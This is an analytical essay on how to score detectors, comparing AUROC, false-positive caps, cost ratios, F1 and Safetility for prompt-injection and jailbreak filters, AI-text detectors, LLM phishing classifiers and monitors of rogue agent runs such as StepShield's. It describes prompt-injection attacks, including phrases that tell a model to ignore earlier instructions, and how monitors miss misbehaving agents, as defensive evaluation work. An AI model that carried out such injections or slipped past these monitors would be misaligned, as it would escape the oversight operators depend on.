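AUROC can miss such differences because FPRs below 1% make up only a hundredth of the area it measures. A detector that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a filter against jailbreaks and prompt injection, reports that the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 on Meta's private benchmark and caught 21.2% of jailbreaks at 1% FPR. The new version has an AUROC of 0.998 and catches 97.5%. AUROC ranks the two correctly, but it rose by only 0.011 while recall at 1% FPR more than quadrupled.

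Ranking detectors by AUROC can also sometimes put them in the wrong order. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested prompt-injection detectors on about 24,000 prompts. They think a low FPR is essential because injections are rare, and they doubt that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use. The first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.765 for InjecGuard, but at 1% FPR Prompt Guard caught 12.8% of injections and InjecGuard caught 20.4%.

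The same tests also show that the ranking of detectors can change with the budget. At 0.1% FPR, Prompt Guard was ahead again, with recall of 9.4% to 6.6%. Jacob and colleagues also trained three sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 model as detectors. The middle size had higher recall than the largest at 1% FPR (71% to 56%) but lower recall at 0.1% (35% to 41%). These results therefore favor the middle size only for an operator who has a reason to choose 1% over 0.1%. Some of these differences may also be noise. At 0.05%, the tightest budget tested, fewer than 12 false alarms determined each threshold.

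### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas call a false-positive budget a policy cap. A school or company decides the highest FPR it will accept, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that limit on relevant texts, and then compares how much AI text the detectors miss. The cap means the same thing whatever scale a detector uses, and an institution can set it without knowing how the detector works. It also separates the decision about how many false accusations to tolerate from the measurement of the detectors.

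They tested the idea on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and a free RoBERTa classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The table gives the lowest and highest share of AI text that each detector missed across the four writing models.

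| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | at a 1% cap | at a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.8% | 96.8–98.3% |

They conclude that only Pangram meets a 0.5% cap on the false-positive rate without losing accuracy. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this result to look for AI use in financial analysts' reports. It uses Pangram because wrongly labelling a human report would distort its analysis more than missing some AI-assisted ones.

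The order of the other two commercial detectors depends on the measure. OriginalityAI has a higher AUROC than GPTZero in nearly every category of text. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, GPTZero misses less AI-written text for three of the four writing models, but at 0.5% OriginalityAI is ahead again.

Jabarian and Imas also tried a false-positive cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram still missed only 1% to 2% of AI text. But 1,992 passages are too few to test such a cap, because a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.05%, five times the limit. Pangram's measured FPR at this setting was 0.05%.

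### Later tests of Pangram

Pangram's low FPR has held up well on human writing from before ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages by 99 authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A detector that flags none of 495 passages could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.6%, so this test alone can't confirm that a detector meets a 0.5% cap.

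Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had a large enough sample. They ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate has an upper bound of 0.11%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the researchers treat as human-written.

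Later tests give much less support to the other half of the 2025 finding, that Pangram keeps its accuracy under a strict cap on false positives. When Epoch AI asked models for a text on a simple topic, Pangram caught all 297 results. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, it missed 10% of the texts overall and 25% of the scientific ones. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite human abstracts, and Pangram's miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. On September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version they tested, and its successor may do better. Still, the cap limits only false positives, so a detector can stay within it while missing a large share of AI text.

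Before it can set a cap, an institution also has to decide which uses of AI it allows. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI had lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if a university forbids AI editing, but if it allows editing they are false positives, and both detectors far exceed any reasonable cap. The institution must also decide which verdicts count as flags. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors had very low FPRs on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted. Counting "mixed" as well made Pangram's FPR much higher, while GPTZero's rose about tenfold only when less confident verdicts also counted.

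The false-positive cap also has to apply to the whole system. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each model, and capped each at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). Flagging every abstract that at least one detector flagged produced an FPR of 11.9%. Setting the thresholds for the combined system brought the FPR back to about 1%. The system still caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites across the 23 models, though it missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

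### GitHub's floor on recall

Sometimes a miss is the worst error for an operator. GitHub scans code for passwords and access keys that developers have accidentally published. Many of its alerts are for strings that only look like keys, so it built an LLM system to filter out those alerts. Hiding a false alert saves a developer a few minutes, but hiding a real one leaves a working key exposed.

In GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, engineers reversed the usual rule and tried to remove as many false positives as possible while keeping recall within a preset limit. They would advance a version that moderately improved precision and stayed within the limit, but not one that greatly improved precision and broke it. Speed, cost and reliability also had to be acceptable.

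The best version removed 95% of the false positives in the test data while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub doesn't report the limit or the recall, so outsiders can't judge how much safety that version gave up. The engineers thought the result justified a live experiment, but didn't consider it proof that the system would work in production.

This is mathematically still the Neyman–Pearson approach, with the two kinds of item swapped, but it can lead to a different decision. Claude Code's monitor needs its second pass to meet a 1% cap on the FPR, but that pass lowers its recall below a 90% floor. The choice between these limits depends on which failure is worse, and Anthropic evidently thought frequent interruptions were worse.

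### The difference between 0.99% and 1.01%

One objection to a hard false-positive budget is that it can pass one detector and fail another that is nearly identical. With a 1% budget and 10,000 legitimate emails, a detector that blocks 99 of them passes, while one that blocks 101 fails.

GPTZero's results show how severe the effect can be. Its FPR was 0.71%, or about 14 of the 1,992 passages, at every threshold that Jabarian and Imas tried between 0.1 and 0.9. A 0.5% cap allows nine. No available threshold would remove only some of the false alarms, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. It therefore missed all AI text at a 0.5% cap, after missing at most 2.9% at a 1% cap. Yet the test couldn't establish that GPTZero's true FPR was above 0.5%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%. Pangram's reported FPR at this cap, 0.50%, works out at ten passages,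 or 0.502%, so strictly it exceeded the cap too.

Defenders of fixed false-positive budgets can reply that the problem mostly disappears when a detector gives finely graded scores. If a detector has an FPR of 1.01% under a 1% cap, the operator can raise the threshold slightly and lose a little recall instead of rejecting the detector. Lowering Pangram's cap from 1% to 0.5% barely changed how much AI text it missed.

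This reply doesn't help with detectors like GPTZero, whose scores bunch together. The lemma's remedy is to act on only some flags, chosen at random. Ignoring three in ten of GPTZero's flags would bring its false-positive rate under the 0.5% cap, with recall of about 70%, but few schools would want to choose at random which students to accuse. The reply also doesn't help with yes-or-no detectors. A 1% cap would reject all four configurations that Litvak recommends, and an operator could only try another prompt or model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, would pass but catches less phishing.

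A better reply is that operators have to set a cap somewhere, and one they announce in advance is harder to relax when a favoured detector narrowly misses it. They can make the cap less arbitrary by comparing detectors at several budgets, as Jacob and colleagues did, and by requiring the whole confidence interval for the FPR to fall below it. The interval requirement takes a lot of data. Even a detector that raises no false alarms must be tested on about 300 legitimate items to show with 95% confidence that its FPR is under 1%, and on about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1%. Operators can do without a cap if they know how much harm each kind of error does.

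## Pricing errors by their cost and frequency

How much harm a detector does depends on what a miss costs, what a false alarm costs and how much of the traffic is harmful. All three vary from one operator to the next, so on the decision-theoretic view no general penalty for false alarms can be right. Each operator should estimate the three quantities and choose the detector with the lowest expected cost:

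**Expected cost per item = b × (1 − recall) × M + (1 − b) × FPR × A**

Here b is the base rate, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Doubling both costs doubles every detector's total cost and leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the ratio of M to A matters for choosing between detectors. An office can therefore decide how many blocked legitimate emails would be as bad as one missed phishing email, without putting a dollar figure on either error.

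The same ratio sets the threshold for a detector that outputs probabilities. Flagging an item with probability p of being harmful avoids an expected cost of p × M from misses and adds an expected cost of (1 − p) × A from false alarms, so it lowers the expected cost whenever p is above A / (A + M). If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

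### Three detectors and 10,000 emails

Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing. It can use Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.2, each with the prompt that Litvak recommends for it, or Gemini 3 Flash with the prompt that reached 88% recall at 0.7% FPR during development. Applying their error rates to 100 phishing emails and 9,900 legitimate ones gives:

| | Phishing missed | Legitimate blocked | Precision |
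|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.3 | 495 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 | 198 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 69 | 56% |

Switching from GPT-5.2 to Grok catches 3.3 more phishing emails but blocks 297 more legitimate ones, or 90 for each extra phishing email caught. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5.2 blocks about 24 more legitimate emails for each extra phishing email caught. Gemini is therefore the best choice if missing a phishing email is less than about 24 times as harmful as blocking a legitimate one, GPT-5.2 is best between about 24 and 90 times, and Grok is best above 90.

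The next table gives the total cost, counted in blocked emails, for three possible prices of a miss.

| | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 528 | 660 | 1,155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 264 | 528 | 1,518 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 189 | 669 | 2,469 |
| No detector | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The break-even prices also depend on the base rate. For any two detectors, the break-even price is the difference in FPR divided by the difference in recall, multiplied by the number of legitimate emails per phishing email.

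| Share of phishing | Gemini is cheapest below | Grok is cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 24 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 240 | 908 |

An office that considers one missed phishing email as bad as 50 blocked legitimate emails should therefore use Grok if a tenth of its mail is phishing, GPT-5.2 if a hundredth is, and Gemini if a thousandth is. Safetility doesn't include the base rate, so it ranks Grok first in all three cases.

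These break-even prices are less exact than they look. Grok's recall is 3.3 points higher than GPT-5.2's on 1,000 phishing emails, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.2 points if the two models' misses are independent. That uncertainty alone means the break-even price of 90 could be anywhere from about 57 to 210. All three FPRs were also measured on legitimate mail that nearly always links to the sender's own domain, so the models would probably block more legitimate emails in a real office.

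### The base-rate argument

Long before language models, security researchers knew how much base rates matter. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000; shorter version 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network with a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so Axelsson treats the day's log as 100,000 ten-record events, two of which are intrusions.

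Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events. It produces about one false alarm a day alongside two genuine ones, so its precision is about 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, its precision falls to 58%. But if it still catches every intrusion and its FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day and its precision falls to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise attacks. Several of the intrusion detectors whose published results he found had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined network.

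Axelsson had to guess how often intrusions occur, and he called these probabilities subjective. A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If checking an alarm takes a minute and an intrusion costs a million dollars, checking 50 alarms to find one intrusion is worthwhile. But Axelsson argued that the security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm. He noted that nobody had yet tested this claim about human behavior in intrusion detection.

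Many tests of detectors still contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) cite three phishing-website detectors whose developers tested them on sets that were half phishing. They think unrealistic base rates explain most of the strong results in the field. In their own collection of about 617,000 web pages, phishing also makes up 46% of the test pages and 24% of a harder, filtered benchmark. From that benchmark they drew 975 smaller sets with base rates from 0.05% to 5%. Sets with a low base rate contain very few phishing pages, so their results vary a lot by chance, and the team averaged over 586 sets at the lowest rate to compensate, compared with 5 at the highest.

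They then measured the precision of several detectors at 90% recall. They fine-tuned GTE, a small language model, on their data and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only a prompt. The linear classifier uses short character sequences and features such as URL length.

| Share of phishing | GTE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
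| 1% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.05% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

Gemini's figures imply a false positive rate of between 1% and 2% in every row. Its warnings are nearly always right at a base rate of 24%, but about 24 in 25 are wrong at a base rate of 0.05%. The base rates cover many kinds of deployment, so operators still have to find out which row matches their deployment.

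The three detectors rank in the same order in every row. When recall is equal, the detector with the lower FPR has higher precision at any base rate. The base rate can change which detector's errors cost least only when one detector has higher recall and the other has a lower FPR, as with Grok and Gemini 3 Flash.

The same arithmetic explains why precision was 60% for the LLM judge and 9% for the pattern matcher, two of the four monitors tested in *StepShield* (January 2026). At the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, 81 of every 1,000 agent runs are rogue. The judge catches 77 of these and raises 51 false alarms, while the pattern matcher catches 70 and raises 715.

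The 60% precision is uncertain because the judge's FPR comes from only 108 clean runs, six of which it flagged. The FPR's confidence interval would put precision between about 42% and 77%. On a larger set with 639 clean runs, the judge's FPR was 36.4% and its recall 62%, which would put its precision at about 13%. The benchmark's developers give this set less weight because its clean runs came from templates they had used in development, which they say made the runs artificially hard for the judge.

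The base rate of 8.1% may be too high as well. The developers call it conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% and more, but those benchmarks are designed to provoke misbehaviour. If 1% of runs were rogue, the judge's precision would fall to about 15%. The developers recommend a judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini when false alarms are a serious concern. It had 88% recall and flagged one of the 108 clean runs, so its precision would be about 50% at the same 1% base rate. At that rate, the original judge would be the better choice only if missing a rogue run were more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

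### What a lost message costs

Early spam researchers included the cost ratio in their scores. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) tested a filter that estimates from a message's words how likely it is to be spam. The paper counted blocking a legitimate message as λ (lambda) times as bad as letting a spam message through.

They chose three values for λ, depending on what happens to blocked mail:

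- **999** if the filter deletes it, because most users would find losing a legitimate message unacceptable.
- **9** if the filter returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, because resending takes more work than deleting a spam message.
- **1** if the filter returns it and the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work.

Their score, the total cost ratio, divides the cost of having no filter by the cost of using one:

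**Total cost ratio = all spam / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam let through)**

A score below 1 means the filter does more harm than good. On 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list, the best version of the filter scored 5.7 with λ at 1 and 3.9 with λ at 9. With λ at 999, two of the four versions scored 0.23, because each had blocked about two of the 2,412 legitimate messages. The other two blocked none and scored 2.9, but only when they used exactly 300 words as evidence. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was unsafe if it deleted mail and useful if senders got a chance to resend blocked messages.

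An operator can therefore make the same detector acceptable by changing what happens after a false alarm. Claude Code's monitor benefits from this because a wrongly blocked action usually leads to a retry. The result at 999 also shows a statistical weakness of cost-weighted scores. When one kind of error is weighted very heavily, one or two events can decide the result, much as they do under a very strict false-positive limit.

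### When a miss costs more

When people screen papers for a systematic review, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Reviewers try to find every study on a question, which can mean checking thousands of titles and abstracts, and some now use language models for this. If the model keeps an irrelevant paper, someone spends a few minutes rejecting it, but if it discards a relevant one, the review may lose that evidence permanently.

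Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, propose a score that gives misses more weight. They start from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a model's verdicts and the correct ones. MCC is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Their weighted version, WMCC, counts each relevant paper w times, and they suggest a default of w = 10.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and its weighted version (WMCC) were recalculated for nine language models on 22 software engineering reviews. One review had 9,695 candidate papers, of which 515 were relevant. The model with the highest MCC differed from the model with the highest WMCC in 12 of the 22 reviews (55%). In all 12, the model with the highest WMCC missed fewer relevant papers.

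| | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept | MCC | WMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the nine models on this review, 94.4%, but it missed 63% of the relevant papers. The disagreements between MCC and WMCC don't depend on setting w to exactly 10. In the 12 reviews, the preferred model changed at a median w of 2.7 and never above 6.4.

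WMCC and expected cost can rank models differently, though. GPT-4o keeps 1,412 more irrelevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini and 196 more relevant ones, or about 7.2 needless checks for each extra relevant paper. GPT-4o scores higher on WMCC once w passes about 3.3. If a reviewer thinks a missed paper is as bad as five needless checks, GPT-4.1 mini has the lower total cost, at 1,461 against 1,893, but GPT-4o still scores higher on WMCC with w at 5.

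Madeyski and colleagues found a similar conflict in a smaller review, where a stricter cut-off had a slightly higher plain cost (177 against 175) but a much better WMCC. They defend WMCC because it credits the stricter cut-off for correctly excluding 18 more irrelevant papers, but the plain cost already includes the work saved by not checking those papers. Anyone who has a cost ratio in mind should probably use the plain cost, which might change the 55%.

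### Who knows the costs, and who pays them

The obvious objection to pricing errors is that nobody knows what they cost. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* lists unequal and uncertain error costs among the problems that make real spam filtering harder than sorting texts in a laboratory. The cost of a missed phishing email is especially uncertain because most do no harm and a few are disastrous. The average cost depends on these rare disasters, which a small company may never have experienced. Litvak cites simulations in which 9% to 20% of people fell for phishing. Most misses are therefore harmless if a person reads whatever the detector lets through, but an agent that follows links on its own may act on all of them.

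Researchers disagree on how heavily to weight misses relative to false alarms even in screening papers, which is a more predictable task. Among the 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, one weighted misses 30 times as heavily as false alarms, while another required 95% recall. Five papers reported how much work a model would save, but none of them accounted for the consequences of missed studies.

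The two kinds of error also harm different people. The spam researchers' cost ratio λ drops from 9 to 1 if the recipient ignores the sender's time. When a company filters its mail, a breach harms the company, while a false alarm harms the job applicant whose email disappears. Adding these harms together assumes that the company is entitled to trade one against the other. A school might reasonably refuse that trade and decide that no number of caught cheats justifies falsely accusing more than one student in a thousand. A cap on the FPR expresses this rule better than a cost ratio.

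Attackers can change both the base rate and the harm done by a missed attack. If a phishing campaign raises the share of phishing from 0.1% to 10% for a week, Grok beats GPT-5.2 when missing a phishing email is more than 8 times as harmful as blocking a legitimate one, down from 908 times before the campaign. Attackers who discover what a detector misses can also save their most damaging attacks for that gap, which raises the average harm of a miss. An operator who sets the ratio of these two harms once a year will often be using the wrong one.

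The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, and every miss the same weight. *StepShield* shows why this can fail for misses. Its LLM judge raised 89% of its successful alarms within three steps of the agent's first rogue action. Its pattern matcher raised only 23% of its successful alarms in that window, which is no better than random timing, and most of its others came before the agent had done anything wrong. Recall counts all of these alarms as catches, although one raised after the agent has deleted a database is worth little more than a miss.

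Counting every false alarm equally conflicts with Litvak's main argument, which is that people stop using a detector that blocks too much. Suppose the office in the example would switch Grok off because it blocked 495 emails. The office would then miss all 100 phishing emails again, and at 200 per miss its cost would be about 20,000 instead of 1,155. A steep penalty like Safetility's could therefore be correct, but only with evidence of the FPR at which users give up.

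### The ratio inside every score

The decision-theoretic reply is that nobody can avoid weighting errors, because every score implies a weighting. The table shows the implied weighting for the example with 1% phishing.

| Score | One missed phishing email is as bad as | Detector it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 blocked email | Gemini 3 Flash |
| F1 | about 2, at Gemini's F1 of 0.68 | Gemini 3 Flash |
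| Recall minus FPR | 99 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Safetility | about 2,650 at GPT-5.2's FPR of 2%, 68 at Grok's 5%, and 9 at an FPR of 10% | Grok 4.1 Fast |

F1 implies that a missed phishing email is only twice as bad as a blocked invoice, and few offices that use it would agree. Recall minus FPR counts one missed phishing email as equal to 99 false alarms, because there are 99 legitimate emails for each phishing email. If phishing became ten times rarer, that number would rise to 999, even though the harm from each error would be unchanged. Under Safetility, the number of false alarms that equal one miss falls steeply as the FPR rises, which fits Litvak's view that false alarms matter most near the limit. A fixed false-positive budget gives false alarms no weight up to the cap and infinite weight beyond it.

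This is a good reply to anyone who prefers F1 because it seems neutral. It doesn't settle how much worse a miss is than a blocked email, but a rough range is often enough. An office that is sure a miss does more harm than 200 blocked emails can choose Grok without knowing whether the true figure is 300 or 3,000. An office that can only put the figure between 10 and 200 might choose GPT-5.2, because its total harm is at most 40% above that of the best option anywhere in that range. Grok could do 2.8 times as much harm as the best option, and Gemini 2.1 times.

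## Whether the choice of score changes which detector wins

In PhishNChips, a different model ranks first on each of four common scores. The table shows six of the 11 models, with Litvak's results averaged over the six role prompts. The F1 column can be calculated from the recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) because half the test emails are phishing.

| Model | Recall | FPR | F1 | Recall minus FPR | Safetility |
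|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 0.73 | 26.8 points | <0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 43.0 points | <0.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 25.0% | 0.73 | 47.1 points | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 0.71 | 50.4 points | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 9.8% | 0.69 | 47.7 points | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 0.44 | 17.6 points | 1.2% |

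Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recall but blocks seven in ten legitimate emails. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but blocks half of legitimate emails. Gemini 3 Flash leads on Recall minus FPR, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leads on Safetility.

The two Gemini models change places because their FPRs are close to tau, where Safetility is steepest. Gemini 3 Flash catches 4.0 points more phishing than the other and blocks 1.3 points more legitimate mail, so it scores higher on Recall minus FPR. Under Safetility, those 1.3 points lower the penalty factor from 0.53 to 0.37, and the extra recall doesn't make up for it. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest recall of all 11 models and comes tenth on Recall minus FPR, but it comes third on Safetility because only the Gemini models block less legitimate mail.

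Nobody deploys an average of six prompts, though, so the more useful test is to compare single configurations.

### Changing tau

Even Safetility can rank the same detectors differently depending on tau. The next table gives Safetility scores at tau = 10% and tau = 1% for five configurations, all using domain-checking prompts. The Gemini 3 Flash figures come from the development run, and the others from the full benchmark.

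| Configuration | Recall | FPR | Recall² | Penalty factor, tau = 10% | Safetility, tau = 10% | Penalty factor, tau = 1% | Safetility, tau = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.7% | 5.0% | 0.935 | 0.970 | 90.7% | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 0.872 | 1.000 | 87.2% | 0.030 | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 3.8% | 0.878 | 0.992 | 87.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0% | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.000 | 77.4% | 0.856 | 66.3% |
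| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 0.6% | 0.671 | 1.000 | 67.1% | 0.928 | 62.2% |

As tau falls, Grok goes from first to last, and the two Gemini models go from the bottom to the top. Solving for the values of tau at which two configurations tie shows that Grok leads only above about 8.4%. GPT-5.2 leads from there down to about 3.0%, Gemini 3 Flash from 3.0% down to about 0.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash below that. The default of 10% is close to a point where the winner changes. An office that set tau at 8% would choose GPT-5.2, by 87% to 85%.

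Grok's place in this order is solid, but the order of the two Gemini models is much less certain. Grok blocked 50 of the 1,000 legitimate emails, and even at an FPR of 3.8%, the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, it would score only 0.1% at tau = 1%. Gemini 3 Flash blocked seven, an FPR of 0.7%, and an eighth would cut its score from 66% to 58%, below Gemini 2.5 Flash. The confidence interval for its FPR runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, so its score could be anywhere from 77% down to 11%. Litvak also developed the prompts on Gemini models, which may inflate their scores.

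The best prompt for a model also depends on tau. Grok's prompt in the table tells it to lean toward blocking. With the plain prompt that only asks it to check domains, Grok has an FPR of 1.1% and a combined recall of about 73% on ordinary and domain-matched phishing. The plain prompt scores 53% at tau = 10%, far below the 90.7% for the prompt in the table, but at tau = 1% it scores about 20%, while the prompt in the table scores 0.03%. Litvak lists each model's best prompt at tau = 10%, so anyone who re-ranks that list for a stricter limit is comparing prompts chosen for a looser one.

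A single Safetility leaderboard would therefore mislead most readers whose limit is well below 10%. It would be better to publish the recall and FPR of all 110 configurations, with confidence intervals, so that readers could apply their own limit. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation models, does some of this. It ranks models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, but also reports false alarms and misses, because the ranking doesn't show which kind of error a model makes.

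### The Nottingham study

PhishNChips tests models that answer yes or no. Akinrele and Gowda, at the University of Nottingham, looked for the same effect in prompt-injection detectors that output scores. They built 16 detectors of increasing complexity:

- **Word frequency**: a logistic regression on single words and word pairs, weighted by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF). Some versions add flags for phrases typical of attacks.
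- **Embeddings**: a logistic regression on numerical representations of a prompt's meaning, taken from an existing model.
- **Fine-tuned language models**: RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two small models that read the whole prompt in context.
- **Hybrids**: combinations of these with a set of hand-written rules.

The rules score prompts for attempts to change who controls the conversation. A prompt gets 3.6 points for telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, 3.1 for imitating a system message and 2.8 for tricks such as encoded text. It can lose 1.2 points if it appears to discuss attacks for research or teaching.

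The training data are small. Akinrele and Gowda pooled 992 prompts from three public collections, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and one by the company Deepset, and used 694 for training, 149 for validation and 149 for testing. They repeated this with three different random splits. They then tested every detector on three other sets, which stayed the same throughout:

- **General jailbreaks**: 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
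- **Hard negatives**: 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection that deliberately includes words such as "ignore" and "system".
- **Standard injections**: 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts from a benchmark by the company Qualifire.

They calculated macro-F1 at each detector's frozen threshold and also reported recall at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR. For each set, the table compares the detector that had the best macro-F1 to another that had higher recall at 1% FPR. The figures are averages over the three splits, plus or minus one standard deviation.

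| Test set | Detector | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% FPR | at 5% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa + rules | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 56% ± 7 | 96% ± 6 | 98% ± 3 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 74% ± 12 | 94% ± 5 | 97% ± 2 |
| General jailbreaks | DeBERTa | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 34% ± 0.4 | 52% ± 3 | 59% ± 4 |
| | RoBERTa + rules | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 46% ± 3 | 59% ± 2 | 63% ± 5 |
| Hard negatives | Word frequency | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 23% ± 9 | 54% ± 10 | 75% ± 8 |
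| | DeBERTa | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 35% ± 19 | 60% ± 37 | 64% ± 38 |
| Standard injections | Embeddings + rules | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 6% ± 0.6 | 24% ± 0.3 | 41% ± 0.9 |
| | RoBERTa + rules | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 12% ± 0.6 | 31% ± 2 | 48% ± 3 |

On each of the four sets, different detectors have the best macro-F1 and the best result at 1% FPR. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that the choice of detector depends on the operating policy, meaning the false-positive budget and what happens to flagged prompts. Given the spread between splits, the evidence for this conclusion is less even than the averages suggest.

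The most striking result is on the hard negatives, where the simplest detector has the best macro-F1, ahead of both fine-tuned language models. DeBERTa overtakes it at 1% and 5% FPR, but this is the least well supported of the reversals. DeBERTa's recall at 5% FPR averages 60% over three splits with a standard deviation of 37 points, so it must have been below 40% on at least one split and above 80% on at least one other. A lead of about 5 points is too small to be meaningful given that spread. The 12-point lead at 1% FPR could also easily be due to chance with only three splits.

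On the training sources, DeBERTa leads by 18 points at 1% FPR, but the test set contains only 40 harmless prompts. One false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%, so "1% FPR" here means no false alarms, and one odd prompt can determine the result. RoBERTa with rules is ahead again at 5% and 10% FPR.

On general jailbreaks, RoBERTa with rules leads at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR, and the gap at 1% is large compared with the spread. DeBERTa leads on macro-F1, but only by about 0.004. The low-FPR results are therefore closer to breaking a tie than to reversing the ranking.

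The ranking clearly reverses only on the standard injections, where the gaps in both macro-F1 and recall at 1% FPR are several times larger than the spread. Even so, an operator limited to a 1% FPR would choose between a detector that misses 94% of injections and one that misses 88%.

The three splits also draw on the same 992 prompts and share the same outside test sets. The standard deviations therefore leave out the uncertainty from testing on a particular few hundred prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

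### Misplaced thresholds

Part of the reversal on standard injections comes from how the thresholds were set and has little to do with how the two measures weigh errors. Macro-F1 uses a threshold frozen on 149 validation prompts from other sources. Akinrele and Gowda read recall at 1% FPR off the test set's own ROC curve, which amounts to choosing the threshold using the test labels. A detector can therefore rank the prompts well and still get a poor macro-F1 because its frozen threshold is too high or too low for the test set.

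RoBERTa without the rules fits this description. On standard injections it has the highest AUROC of the 16 detectors, 0.84, but a macro-F1 of only 0.64. Embeddings with rules have an AUROC of 0.80 and a macro-F1 of 0.73. An operator who could reset the threshold on local traffic would probably prefer RoBERTa, and one who had to use the frozen threshold would prefer the embeddings.

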